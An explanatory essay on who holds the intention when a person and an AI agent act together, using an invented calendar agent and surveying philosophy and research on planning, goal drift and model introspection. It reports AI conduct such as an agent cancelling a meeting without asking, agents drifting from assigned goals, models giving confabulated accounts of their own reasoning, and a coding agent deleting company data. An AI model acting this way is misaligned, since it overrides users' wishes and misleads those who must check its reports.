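# Who holds the intention when a person and an AI assistant act together

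## What does it mean to ask who intended an action?

An AI assistant is a system that helps a person with a task, whether it only suggests or also acts. An AI agent is an assistant that chooses and carries out several steps itself, using tools such as email, a command line or a payment account. A person delegates to an agent by giving it a goal and leaving some or all of the means to it. When people delegate to other people and something goes wrong, one can at least ask everyone involved what they meant to do. When software chooses the means, it is much less clear whom to ask, and neither the person nor the agent may have planned the result as a whole. Who intended an action also matters outside philosophy, because blame often depends on it, as do parts of the law.

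In an invented case, an office manager types "clear next week's calendar conflicts" to an agent that can edit her calendar and send email. On Tuesday, a client meeting with three people overlaps with an internal budget review with nine. The agent keeps the review because it has more people, cancels the client meeting and sends the client an apology. The manager wanted to keep the client meeting, and she learns of the cancellation only when the client writes back.

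Someone can intend an action like this at three levels. The goal is the desired result, here a week with no overlapping entries. The plan is the chosen means, here keeping the entry with more people whenever two clash. A step is a single act, such as deleting Tuesday's client meeting. The manager supplied the goal, and the agent supplied the plan and took the steps. If she had gone through the calendar herself, the goal, plan and steps would all have been hers, and nobody would bother to distinguish them.

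Even the goal is vaguer than it looks. "Clear" could mean delete, move to another day, or ask the people concerned what suits them. The manager may well have had none of these in mind when she typed the word.

### One act under many descriptions

Much of the modern discussion starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. Someone who says he knocked over a cup because a face at the window made him jump is naming a cause, whereas someone who says he killed a man because the man had killed his father is giving a reason. A person who replies "I was not aware I was doing that" is denying that the question applies.

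That last reply is interesting because a person can be aware of an action under one description and unaware of it under another. Anscombe gives the example, included among the extracts in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, of a man who knows he is sawing a plank but has no idea that it is one of Smith's planks. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action, which is intentional under the first description but not the second.

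So "did she intend it?" is an incomplete question until somebody says under what description. What the manager did was type a line. Under the description "telling the agent to clear the conflicts", she did it intentionally. Under the description "calling off the client", she did not: ask her why she called off the client and she will say, truthfully, that she didn't know she had. (Whether the agent's deletion counts as something *she* did at all is a further question, and a harder one.)

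Anscombe's best-known case shows how the descriptions fit together. A man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump and fills the water supply of a house. Someone has contaminated the source and told him about it, so he is also poisoning the people who live there. If he is part of the plot, each description gives the intention behind the ones before it. He moves his arm to pump, pumps to fill the supply, and fills the supply to poison the household. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, points out that planning goes through the same descriptions in reverse, from the end to the means.

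The pumper can answer each successive "Why?" about his action. In the calendar case, the assistant can answer only the first two. It deleted Tuesday's client meeting because that meeting had fewer people in it, and it chose between the two meetings to remove the overlap. Only the manager can say why she wanted overlaps removed. She might well answer that she wanted to be able to attend the meetings that mattered, which the deletion prevented.

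Anscombe considered a similar case, in which a man directs a project without seeing it. He knows what is going on because he gave the orders, but she asked how this could be knowledge if nobody carries them out. The manager's problem is stranger because the agent did carry out her order, on one valid reading of it.

### Intentions as plans

Anscombe concentrated on action under way, while the philosopher Michael Bratman began with intentions for the future and what people use them for. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, argued that an intention is a distinct state of mind, not just a mixture of desire and belief. A person who knows there isn't time today to both play basketball and finish a paper can still rationally want to do both, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

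Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to settle some things early, and people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. His example is a plan to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial because it leaves open how he will get to the airport, so he still has to work that out. His other plans limit the options. An afternoon limousine would otherwise suit him, but he is meeting an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing it against a cab or a bus. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility".

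Intentions are also stable, in that a person who has settled on a plan normally doesn't reconsider it unless something relevant changes. Bratman thinks this can be reasonable even when reconsidering would have changed the person's mind, because reconsidering takes time and disrupts other plans that depend on the original one.

This explains fairly exactly what went wrong on Tuesday. The manager intended to clear the week, which left the problem of how to do it. Her intention to see the client should have ruled out one of the solutions. When she plans for herself, she applies that filter without noticing. The agent took over the problem without the filter because nothing in the calendar marked the client meeting as fixed.

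It also matters whether she intended to keep the meeting or would merely have liked to. If she had prepared for it and arranged her Tuesday morning around it, the agent disrupted a plan, but if she would just have been a little sorry to lose it, the agent only went against a wish.

Bratman's theory has been applied to artificial agents as well as people. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) used it to design an agent whose plans would limit how much further reasoning it had to do.

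Bratman and Anscombe disagree about what kind of thing an intention is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), most work since the 1970s has accepted that an intention for the future is a mental state. Anscombe's followers resist this, and some hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. To find who intended an action, one would look on Bratman's view for whoever had the commitment that guided the planning, and on Anscombe's for whoever can give the reasons for what happened. A workable definition, closer to Bratman's view, is that an intention is a commitment to bring something about, which guides further planning and action. Anscombe's point that an action can be intentional under one description but not another holds on either view.

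An intention is also more than a prediction. Anscombe illustrates the difference with a man who goes round a shop with a list while a detective follows him, writing down whatever he puts in the basket. The two lists may end up identical. But if list and basket don't match, Thompson explains, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper corrects his basket. Similarly, when the manager finds the client meeting gone, she tries to get it back rather than revising her opinion of what her week contains.

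### Intended or only foreseen

In a slightly different case, the manager thinks the assistant will probably drop the client meeting, and she sends the instruction anyway. She foresaw the loss, but did she intend it?

The standard illustration of the difference between intending a result and foreseeing it comes from the ethics of war. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, a terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while a tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. The deaths may be equally numerous and equally certain, but the terror bomber intends them and the tactical bomber only foresees them. Many people think this difference can make the tactical raid permissible when the terror raid is not.

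Bratman's test for whether someone intends a result is whether they look for ways to bring it about. A man who runs a marathon expects to wear down his sneakers, but he doesn't look for ways to wear them down. He does intend to reach the track by nine o'clock, so he works out how to get there. By the same test, the loss of the client meeting was a side effect if the manager would not have removed it some other way had the agent left it in place. If she had wanted to be rid of the client and used a vague instruction as cover, she would have checked whether the meeting was gone and, if it wasn't, removed it herself.

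People can do something intentionally without, strictly speaking, intending it. Bratman argues for this with the example of an ambidextrous player who plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The player knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both targets. He hits one by skill, in the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. But if he intended to hit that target, he must equally have intended to hit the other, and it would be irrational to intend two things he knows to be incompatible. Since it is not irrational to try for both, Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither. The argument depends on holding intentions to a strict standard of consistency, but that standard is hard to give up if the purpose of intentions is to coordinate a person's life. So "who intended this?" and "who did this intentionally?" can have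 different answers.

Philosophers disagree about where to draw this line. Suppose the man at the pump is just a hired hand who learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on intention classes the poisoning as something he does intentionally but does not intend. For Anscombe, if he says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job, he has not given the kind of answer that makes the poisoning intentional, though she then asked whether a man can settle what he intends just by saying so. The label matters less than one might fear. In a pamphlet opposing an honorary degree for President Truman, Anscombe allowed that foreseen deaths in a careful attack on military targets are not murder, but added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder". On that view, deliberately not thinking about what will happen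 does little to excuse a person.

### What depends on the answer

"Responsible" covers several things, and intention bears on them differently.

A person is answerable for an action when others may rightly ask for her reasons. This is closest to intention, since Anscombe's "Why?" also asks for reasons. Zhang and Varshney (2025), in *Conceptualizing Agency*, apply her question to a man who sketches a robot and lets an AI tool draw the arm. If asked why he shaded it that way, he can only say that the AI rendered it like that. They conclude that he has lost some of his understanding of what he is doing and why. That seems right, but we can still ask him why he kept the shading. Similarly, the manager cannot explain why the client lost out to the budget review, but we can fairly expect her to explain why she handed over the whole week without saying which meetings to protect.

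Accountability means having to answer for an outcome, and bear the consequences, under some rule or institution. If the calendar is the manager's job, her director can hold her accountable for the lost meeting whatever she intended. Her intentions may still affect how the director treats her, because giving a careless instruction is a lesser offence than deliberately getting rid of a client. Moral blame doesn't always require intention either. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of a drunk driver who injures someone by accident.

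Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished for harm, and whether it depends on intention varies from rule to rule. If the firm's contract with the client sets a fee for late cancellation, the firm owes the fee whatever anyone intended. If the manager had used the agent to cheat the client, a charge of fraud would depend on what she meant to do.

### Suggestions, advice and delegation

How much of an action a person can have intended also depends on how she works with the assistant. Suppose it had asked her, "Cancel Tuesday's client meeting?" and she had clicked yes. She would have been accepting the assistant's suggestion, but she would have seen a description of the step that she understood, and the step would have happened because she agreed. People do click without reading, though, and then it is doubtful how much they have agreed to.

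Or she might ask the assistant which of the two meetings to keep, take its advice to keep the budget review, and cancel the client meeting herself. She knows what she is doing, so she intends the cancellation in the ordinary sense. But part of her reason is the assistant's recommendation, and she may be unable to judge whether that recommendation was any good.

In the original case, she delegated the task and was never asked about the particular step. A task can shift between delegation and suggestion partway through. If an agent must ask before it emails anyone outside the firm, that step becomes a suggestion, while the rest of the job remains delegated.

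### The candidate answers

Who intended to cancel the client meeting? Philosophers already disagree about who holds the intention when several people act together, and an AI agent adds more possible answers.

- The person: the manager intended it, because it was done in pursuit of her goal and on her instruction.
- The assistant: the agent intended it, because the agent selected that meeting and cancelled it.
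- Both jointly: manager and agent shared an intention to clear the week, and the cancellation was part of carrying it out.
- The extended person: the agent was working as a part of the manager's own mind, so the intention was hers even though some of it lay outside her head.
- The team: manager and agent together made up a group with aims of its own, and the group intended it.
- Nobody: the meeting disappeared without anyone's having intended that, which leaves open whether anyone can fairly take the blame.

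## Can an AI assistant have an intention of its own?

The calendar agent chose the client meeting and cancelled it, so it is an obvious candidate for having intended the cancellation, if software can intend anything. Philosophers have three main answers to whether software can have intentions, and they disagree more about what an intention is than about what computers can do.

### What would make it an intention

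If an intention is whatever plays the planning role that Bratman described, then having one doesn't require a brain. AI researchers noticed this early, and in 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque gave a formal account of intention as "choice with commitment". *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) applies the idea to current AI agents and argues that being able to do more things doesn't by itself make a system more of an agent.

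Some agents fit this description literally. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses "language agents", which consist of a language model (a program trained on a large amount of writing to continue a text) and files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Suppose the calendar agent writes "where two meetings clash, keep the larger" in one of these files on Monday, and follows that rule for the rest of the week instead of considering each clash afresh. The rule then works for the agent much as a plan does for a person. Fourie's *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) explains a similarly undemanding definition by the philosopher Christian List, in which an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. List thinks firms and courts really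 are agents by this definition.

Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that if treating a system as having beliefs and aims reliably predicts what it will do, then it has beliefs and aims in the only sense that matters. Someone playing against a chess program, for example, does better to assume that it wants to protect its queen than to work through its code. Someone who thinks the calendar agent aims to keep larger meetings would predict that on Thursday it will drop a lunch for two in favour of a training session for twenty. If it drops the training session, that interpretation was wrong, and perhaps the agent was keeping whichever entry was older.

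John Searle thought this leaves out the main thing. His argument concerns intentionality, the philosophers' word for the way a thought is *about* something. Beliefs and fears have it, as well as intentions. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the argument to language models. A thermometer showing 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, whereas a person who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard is mistaken. The thermometer's intentionality derives from people, and Keshet holds that the same is true of everything a language model produces.

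Keshet thinks responsibility requires commitments. In his view, an agent can have commitments only if it has intentionality of its own and can take its actions as its own. A language model computes probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software then uses them to draw a fragment at random. Keshet argues that this randomness isn't choice, and that models that write out reasoning first are only repeating the same process.

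Keshet is right about randomness, though hardly anyone bases the case for machine intentions on it. His argument from the mechanism is weaker. A complete description of a brain's chemistry wouldn't mention commitments either, so their absence from a description of sampling proves little. Keshet also relies on Searle's claim that manipulating symbols by rules can never give them meaning for the system itself, which anyone who defines intentions by their role in planning will reject. He adds that models trained only on text have no contact with what their words refer to, but this applies less clearly to an agent that deletes a meeting and then reads the client's reply.

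A model's words can also have meaning without the model meaning anything by them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point against the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who argues that a model's words are about the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and the world to produce them. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. The paper finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them.

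If an intention is a commitment that guides planning, then whether a machine has intentions depends on whether it has states that work this way. Experiments can show whether it has such states, but are unlikely to settle whether they mean anything to the machine.

### A test for what an agent intended

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases its definition of intention on whether an agent would still act the same way if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. Alice wouldn't bother watering her plants if they were certain to grow without it, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car, which was parked nearby. He would have lit the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so he didn't intend to destroy it. More precisely, an agent intended to cause an outcome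 by an action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too.

They were refining a definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, who also use the framework to give a formula for degrees of blame. The framework needs a list of possible actions, a causal model of what each would lead to, probabilities where the agent is unsure, and a utility for each result, meaning a number for how good it is from the agent's point of view. The agent intended an *action* if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and expected no alternative to be better. For outcomes, write EU for expected utility, *a* for what the agent did, and REF(*a*) for the alternatives we compare it with. The agent intended to affect the outcomes *O* if *O* is all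 or part of some set *O′* for which

EU(*a*) ≤ the highest EU of any *a′* in REF(*a*), with *O′* fixed as *a* would have left it,

and no smaller part of *O′* would be enough. That last condition keeps side effects out. The definition uses sets because people often act for several reasons at once. Someone might give to charity to help people, to look good and to save tax, when no single benefit would have been enough.

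In the calendar case, suppose the agent gets 10 points for removing the overlap and one point for each person whose meeting survives, and loses one point for each deletion. Deleting the three-person client meeting removes the overlap and keeps the nine-person review, so it scores 10 + 9 − 1 = 18. Leaving the calendar alone keeps both meetings but also the overlap, so it scores 9 + 3 = 12, and the agent deletes the client meeting. We find out what the agent intended by holding one outcome fixed at a time and checking whether leaving the calendar alone then scores at least as well.

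| What happens whatever the agent does | Value of what the agent did | Value of leaving the calendar alone | Did the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 18 | 12 | |
| The overlap disappears | 18 | 22 | Yes |
| The client meeting disappears | 18 | 19 | Yes, as a means |
| The client is annoyed | 18 | 12 | No |

If a colleague had already moved the review to Wednesday, or the client had cancelled, there would have been no overlap and the agent would have had no reason to delete anything. So by this test, the agent intended to lose the client meeting as a way of removing the overlap. It did not intend to annoy the client, because her annoyance doesn't affect its points. The manager intended neither to lose the meeting nor to annoy the client.

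Whether the agent intended to keep the budget review depends on what we compare its action with. It did not if the alternative was leaving the calendar alone, which would also have kept the review. Now suppose the alternative was deleting the review, which is worth 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. That value stays at 12 if we guarantee that the overlap disappears, and falls to 11 if we guarantee only that the review survives, because the overlap remains. Guaranteeing both raises it to 21, more than the action's 18, so in this case the agent did intend to keep the review. In a similar example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a man chooses between two jobs with the same pay. He intends to earn the money if his choice is compared with not working, but not if it is compared with taking the other job.

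The answer also depends on how finely the model divides up events. If a single variable covers both "the meeting disappears" and "the client is let down", then the agent intended to let the client down. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention is relative to a model and that people may disagree about which model is right. This seems tolerable in philosophy but a more serious problem in court.

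Ward and colleagues found a different problem with the 2018 definition, under which an agent intends a particular result only if it regards that result as the best of those it thinks possible. Imagine a video app that shows addictive clips to keep people watching. The best result for the app is that the viewer falls asleep with the video running, which the app cannot bring about. The 2018 definition implies that the app intends only this result and not the ordinary watching it does cause. The 2024 version fixes the problem by counting an outcome as intended only in the circumstances where the agent's choice made a difference to it.

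We can't directly observe a real agent's utilities, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which we secure the outcome in advance and see whether the system does something else. They prove that this matches the original definition if the system always does what is best for it, however its surroundings change, and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They tried it on GPT-4, a language model from 2023, by telling it to make a user say "banana". GPT-4 hinted at a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued when the user mentioned an apple instead.

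The test can also contradict what designers believe about their own system. In the video game CoinRun, one program learned to play on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin.

Another GPT-4 trial shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". More plausibly, as Ward and colleagues suggest, the extra sentence made it apparent what the instructions were for, or led GPT-4 to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. A naive reading of the test would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once the user already knew how. It is hard to secure an outcome by adding words to a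 prompt without changing something else.

The behavioural test is also very easy to pass. A thermostat doesn't switch on the heating if the room is already warm, so by this test it intends to warm the room. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it suits a system better the more that system behaves like a rational agent. That is close to Dennett's view, and anyone who agrees with Searle will remain unpersuaded.

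### Do language models plan ahead?

A system could pass a behavioural test without having anything like a plan inside it. Rhyme is a convenient way to check, because a model could write the second line of a couplet with or without choosing the rhyming word in advance. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvisation, where the model selects a rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line, from planning, where it selects the word first and builds the line towards it.

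Anthropic studied the internal activity of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, the researchers found activity representing "rabbit", the word that would end the line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". They then introduced activity representing either "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the introduced word in 70% of cases, and it usually wrote a sensible sentence leading up to it.

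Results for other models are more mixed, partly because researchers have different standards for planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if an internal state causes a later word and also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They gave five Qwen-3 models sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to settle on "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a". Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), reliably got "an" right, and it did worse when its internal features for "accountant" were switched off. On couplets, though, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

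Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, distinguish information a model contains from information it uses. In the larger models from three families, they could identify the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. They then replaced that state with one from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, 63% of the new lines switched to the other rhyme, though with only five pairs of prompts the true figure could plausibly be between 48% and 78%. In every other model they tested, the swap had almost no effect, because those models referred back to the first line's rhyming word as they wrote. *What's the plan?* (2026), however, reports evidence of planning in 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

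So at least some language models settle on a word and then write towards it, which is a small example of the role Bratman gave to intentions. This counts against the idea that a model can't plan ahead if it produces one fragment at a time. But these plans cover about eight words, while the calendar agent's plan covers a week. For longer tasks, much of an agent's plan is in text that it writes and rereads, and the question is whether the agent sticks to that plan.

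### Does the agent keep its goal?

Bratman also expected intentions to be stable. Researchers call an agent's tendency to move away from the goal in its instructions "goal drift". *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured it by giving agents competing goals, or by having them temporarily pursue another goal as a means to the main one. Some runs exceeded 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models process), roughly the length of a novel. All the agents tended to drift more when they had to adapt over a long period and their surroundings pushed them towards another goal.

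More recent agents do better, with an odd exception. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents with the goal of maximising profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation held to it well under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often went on drifting. A person who takes over a colleague's half-finished work can be misled too, but someone firmly committed to the goal would be expected to notice eventually that the work doesn't serve it. These agents seem to have taken their goal partly from the record of what "they" had been doing.

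A manager can rely on her own intention to last through a lunch break, but an AI agent's commitment may last only as long as the text in its context supports it. Someone else may have written that text, which makes it hard to say whose commitment it was.

### Asking the agent why

Anscombe tied intentional action to the question "Why?", but asking an AI assistant why it did something may not reveal whether it had an intention. A language model will nearly always give a fluent reason, and the process that produces that reason may have little to do with the one that produced the action.

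Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the total while another computed the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When it was asked how it had done this, its answer described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. People explain addition this way, and the model had learned to give such explanations separately from learning to add.

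Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell an output it intended from one that someone else inserted. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but forced the answer to be a random word. When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it normally replied that it had been an accident. Lindsey repeated the trial after adding the internal pattern for the word to the model's processing of the original sentence, as though the model had already been thinking of it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, the model called the word an accident significantly less often, but only when he added the pattern at the right depth in the network. It also made up reasons why the word had occurred to it. Adding the pattern after the forced answer had no similar effect.

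In this experiment, the model was apparently checking its answer against some trace of what it had been about to say, not just rereading the conversation. That trace at least resembles an intention, and it is in tension with Keshet's claim that language models have no standpoint from which to endorse or disown what they produce. But Lindsey could forge the trace, and the model then defended a choice it had never made. Models' views of their own states are also unreliable in general. In another experiment in the same paper, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected a planted concept in only about 20% of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*.

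*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer insertions. The researchers found trivial questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games, and then wrote text in the model's name arguing for the opposite. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never identified its own text as foreign. Asking in a more helpful way raised detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%. The model often went back to its usual preference without reporting anything wrong.

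The results for coding work are more worrying for anyone investigating an accident. Wang and colleagues showed models the records of programming tasks and asked whether the work was theirs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to answer yes for successful attempts than for failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 answered no for nearly every record, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting marks unrelated to authorship also changed the answers.

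When an agent explains itself after an incident, as a coding agent did in its "confession" after deleting data at the company PocketOS, the explanation may be accurate, but its fluency is no reason to think so. The agent can read the record of what it did and write a plausible motive to fit. If the calendar agent explains that it "prioritised the larger meeting", it would be better to test the explanation by running the agent again with nine people in the client meeting and three in the review, and seeing which meeting it deletes.

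### Scoring intentionality

*Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) proposes a Functional Intentionality Test, which measures how far a system behaves like something with intentions, not whether it has any. Assessors would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose (it works towards a stable objective), foresight (it anticipates consequences), volition (it starts tasks without a prompt), temporal commitment (it persists through time and interruptions) and coherence (its steps fit its ends). The average determines a level from 0 to 4, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari give a score of about 3.0 to a hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little supervision, and suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its changes to key clauses.

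An average can hide the most important score. A system with full marks for everything except foresight, where it gets zero, would score 16/5 = 3.2. That puts it on the same level as the contract assistant, though it takes no account of consequences and is presumably much more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari do recommend looking at the separate scores when deciding what to restrict. They also say that nobody has yet validated the test, that human scorers may disagree, and that a system might display intentional behaviour under assessment but not sustain it in real use.

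Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object to treating agency as a matter of degree. They think a threshold is needed because people rely on machines but trust agents. An agent's actions and goals, in their view, must always depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the ways it can act, and on its surroundings. They judged that the language models of the time did not meet this standard, but thought that adding a memory and tools might be enough. Many AI agents now have both, so by the paper's own criteria, its conclusion may need revisiting.

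A high score would be good evidence that a system pursues aims in an organised way, which is most of what Bratman's role requires and all that Dennett requires. It would not show that the system's states mean anything to it, and Chiappetta and Mahari don't claim that it would. It also wouldn't make the system able to take the blame. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, the capacity to create or change legal rights and duties by acting. A company has legal agency whether or not it has a conscience, and whether an AI system should have it is a legal decision that a test can't settle. The score also describes the system in general, so it doesn't show whether the agent intended to lose the client meeting on Tuesday. To find that out, somebody would have to rerun Tuesday's events as if the client had already cancelled.

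## Do a person and an AI assistant share an intention when they work together?

A case in which the manager and the agent work side by side is a fairer test of shared intention than the cancelled client meeting, because the agent cancelled that meeting while the manager was busy with something else. Suppose that on Thursday, after apologising to the client, the manager sits down with the agent to sort out the following week. The agent lists four clashes. She tells it to leave the client alone this time, and it suggests moving the budget review to Wednesday. She moves a lunch herself without mentioning it. The agent rereads the calendar, finds that one clash has gone, and discards the email it had drafted about the lunch. After twenty minutes the week is clear, and she tells a colleague, "We've sorted it out."

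People use "we" loosely, and even a driver alone in his car might say "we made good time". Philosophers who study shared intention ask what makes "we intend to" true when it means more than "I intend to, and so do you".

### Four accounts of acting together

*Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior* (Ludwig, 2007) quotes an example from Searle in which people sitting around a park run to a shelter because it has started to rain. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are doing something together. Since the movements match, Searle thinks the difference must be in what each dancer has in mind, which he calls a "we-intention". In his view, no collection of ordinary "I intend" states adds up to a we-intention, even when combined with beliefs about what everyone else intends.

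Searle also insists that only individuals have minds, so each we-intention belongs to one person, who may be wrong that anyone else is taking part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of someone who thinks he is helping another man push a stalled car, when the man is only stretching his calves before a run. He still has a we-intention. So the manager can have a we-intention about her calendar whatever the agent is like. To share it, she needs a partner who has one too, and Searle did not think a computer program could have one.

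Christopher Kutz and Raimo Tuomela start from a simpler intention, to do one's own part in a joint activity, which Kutz calls a participatory intention. Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, doubts that this is enough. If my part in our walk is just to walk at a certain pace, I can intend to do it while also intending to trip you up. But if my part is "my share of our walking together", I can hardly intend it until we have settled that we are walking together, which is what we wanted to explain.

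Bratman tries to build shared intention out of the ordinary plans of individuals. Bratman, in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, uses the example of two people travelling to Boston, and sets five conditions:

- Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together. ("Together" has a weak sense here that would also cover strangers on the same plane, since otherwise the definition would be circular.)
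- Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out throwing the other person into the trunk of a car.
- Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, or "mesh", and that they respond to each other along the way.
- Each will keep the intention if the other does, and only if the other does, other things being equal.
- All of this is largely out in the open between them.

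Two people who both intend to paint a house don't yet meet the third condition if one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. They can meet it even if they have quite different reasons for painting the house.

Under these conditions, if I intend that *we* get to Boston and you can't manage your luggage, my own intention gives me a reason to carry a bag, because I won't get what I intend if you miss the plane. Bratman thinks cooperation can come from this kind of consistency between a person's intentions and actions, without a special type of intention or a group mind.

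Margaret Gilbert thinks that no set of personal intentions could be enough for a shared intention, and she has three criteria that any account of shared intention must meet. The *disjunction* criterion is that people can share an intention that none of them personally intends to carry out. Suppose two friends agree to hike to the top of a hill, but on the way up each privately decides to stop halfway. If a passer-by asks how far they are going, either can still truthfully answer that their plan is to reach the top. The *concurrence* criterion is that neither person can change or cancel the plan alone, unless they agreed beforehand that they could. If two people are walking to the shops and one announces that she is going no further, the other will feel that she can't decide that alone. The *obligation* criterion is that each person owes it to the other to play their part, so each has the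 standing to demand that the other do so and to complain if they don't.

On Gilbert's own account, which meets all three, the parties have a joint commitment. Each openly expresses readiness to commit together with the others, and once this is common knowledge, they are all committed to acting, as far as possible, like a single body with that intention. Because they made the commitment together, they can only end it together.

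### Testing the scheduling agent

The table compares Thursday's work with each of these requirements. Work that fails one of Bratman's conditions could still involve a shared intention, because he claims only that his five conditions are sufficient for one, and allows that something else might be too.

| Requirement | What happens on Thursday | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that "we" do it (Bratman) | The agent works towards a clear week | Depends on whether software can have intentions |
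| Each intends it by way of the other's intention (Bratman) | The agent uses the manager's decisions and doesn't try to get round them | Met in behaviour; the rest depends on machine intention |
| Plans mesh (Bratman) | The agent fits in with whatever she has told it or written down | Partly met |
| Each responds to the other (Bratman) | The agent adjusts to her corrections and her edits | Met in behaviour |
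| Each persists if, and only if, the other does (Bratman) | The agent stops when told; she can carry on without it | Fails on her side |
| It is all in the open (Bratman) | She can read the agent's plan, but not everything that produced it | Partly met |
| Each intends to do their part (Kutz) | The agent does its part | Met in behaviour; the rest depends on machine intention |
| Each has a we-intention (Searle) | The agent writes "we" | Fails, if Searle is right about computers |
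| Neither can cancel alone (Gilbert) | She can cancel whenever she likes | Fails |
| Each owes the other their part (Gilbert) | She has no claim on the agent itself | Fails |

The agent does best on responsiveness. When it discarded the email about the lunch, it was adjusting to something she had done, to help reach the result they were both working towards. But responsiveness alone is weak evidence of a shared intention. In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger happens to keep pace beside them. All three avoid bumping into one another, yet the friends aren't walking *with* the stranger.

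Meshing is harder because the agent can only fit in with plans it knows about. A human assistant might not have known on Tuesday that the client meeting mattered either, but would probably have asked before cancelling it. Bratman's condition concerns what each party is trying to do, so an agent that asks "Are any of these fixed?" comes closer to meeting it than one that guesses well. Similarly, a coding agent that shares a file with a programmer can fit its changes to hers if it rereads the file before saving. Otherwise, it may overwrite her work.

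The persistence condition fails because the manager's intention doesn't depend on the agent. If the agent crashed after the second clash, she would do the other two by hand. Bratman suggests several ways two people's intentions could depend on each other. A trip might be no fun alone, each might need the other's help, or they might have exchanged promises. Only the need for help seems to apply here, and only when the manager couldn't do the job herself. Someone who can't program, for instance, may well give up on building a website if her coding agent stops working. Whether the agent continues, in turn, depends on what the manager says rather than what she intends. If she changes her mind and goes home without telling it, it will carry on.

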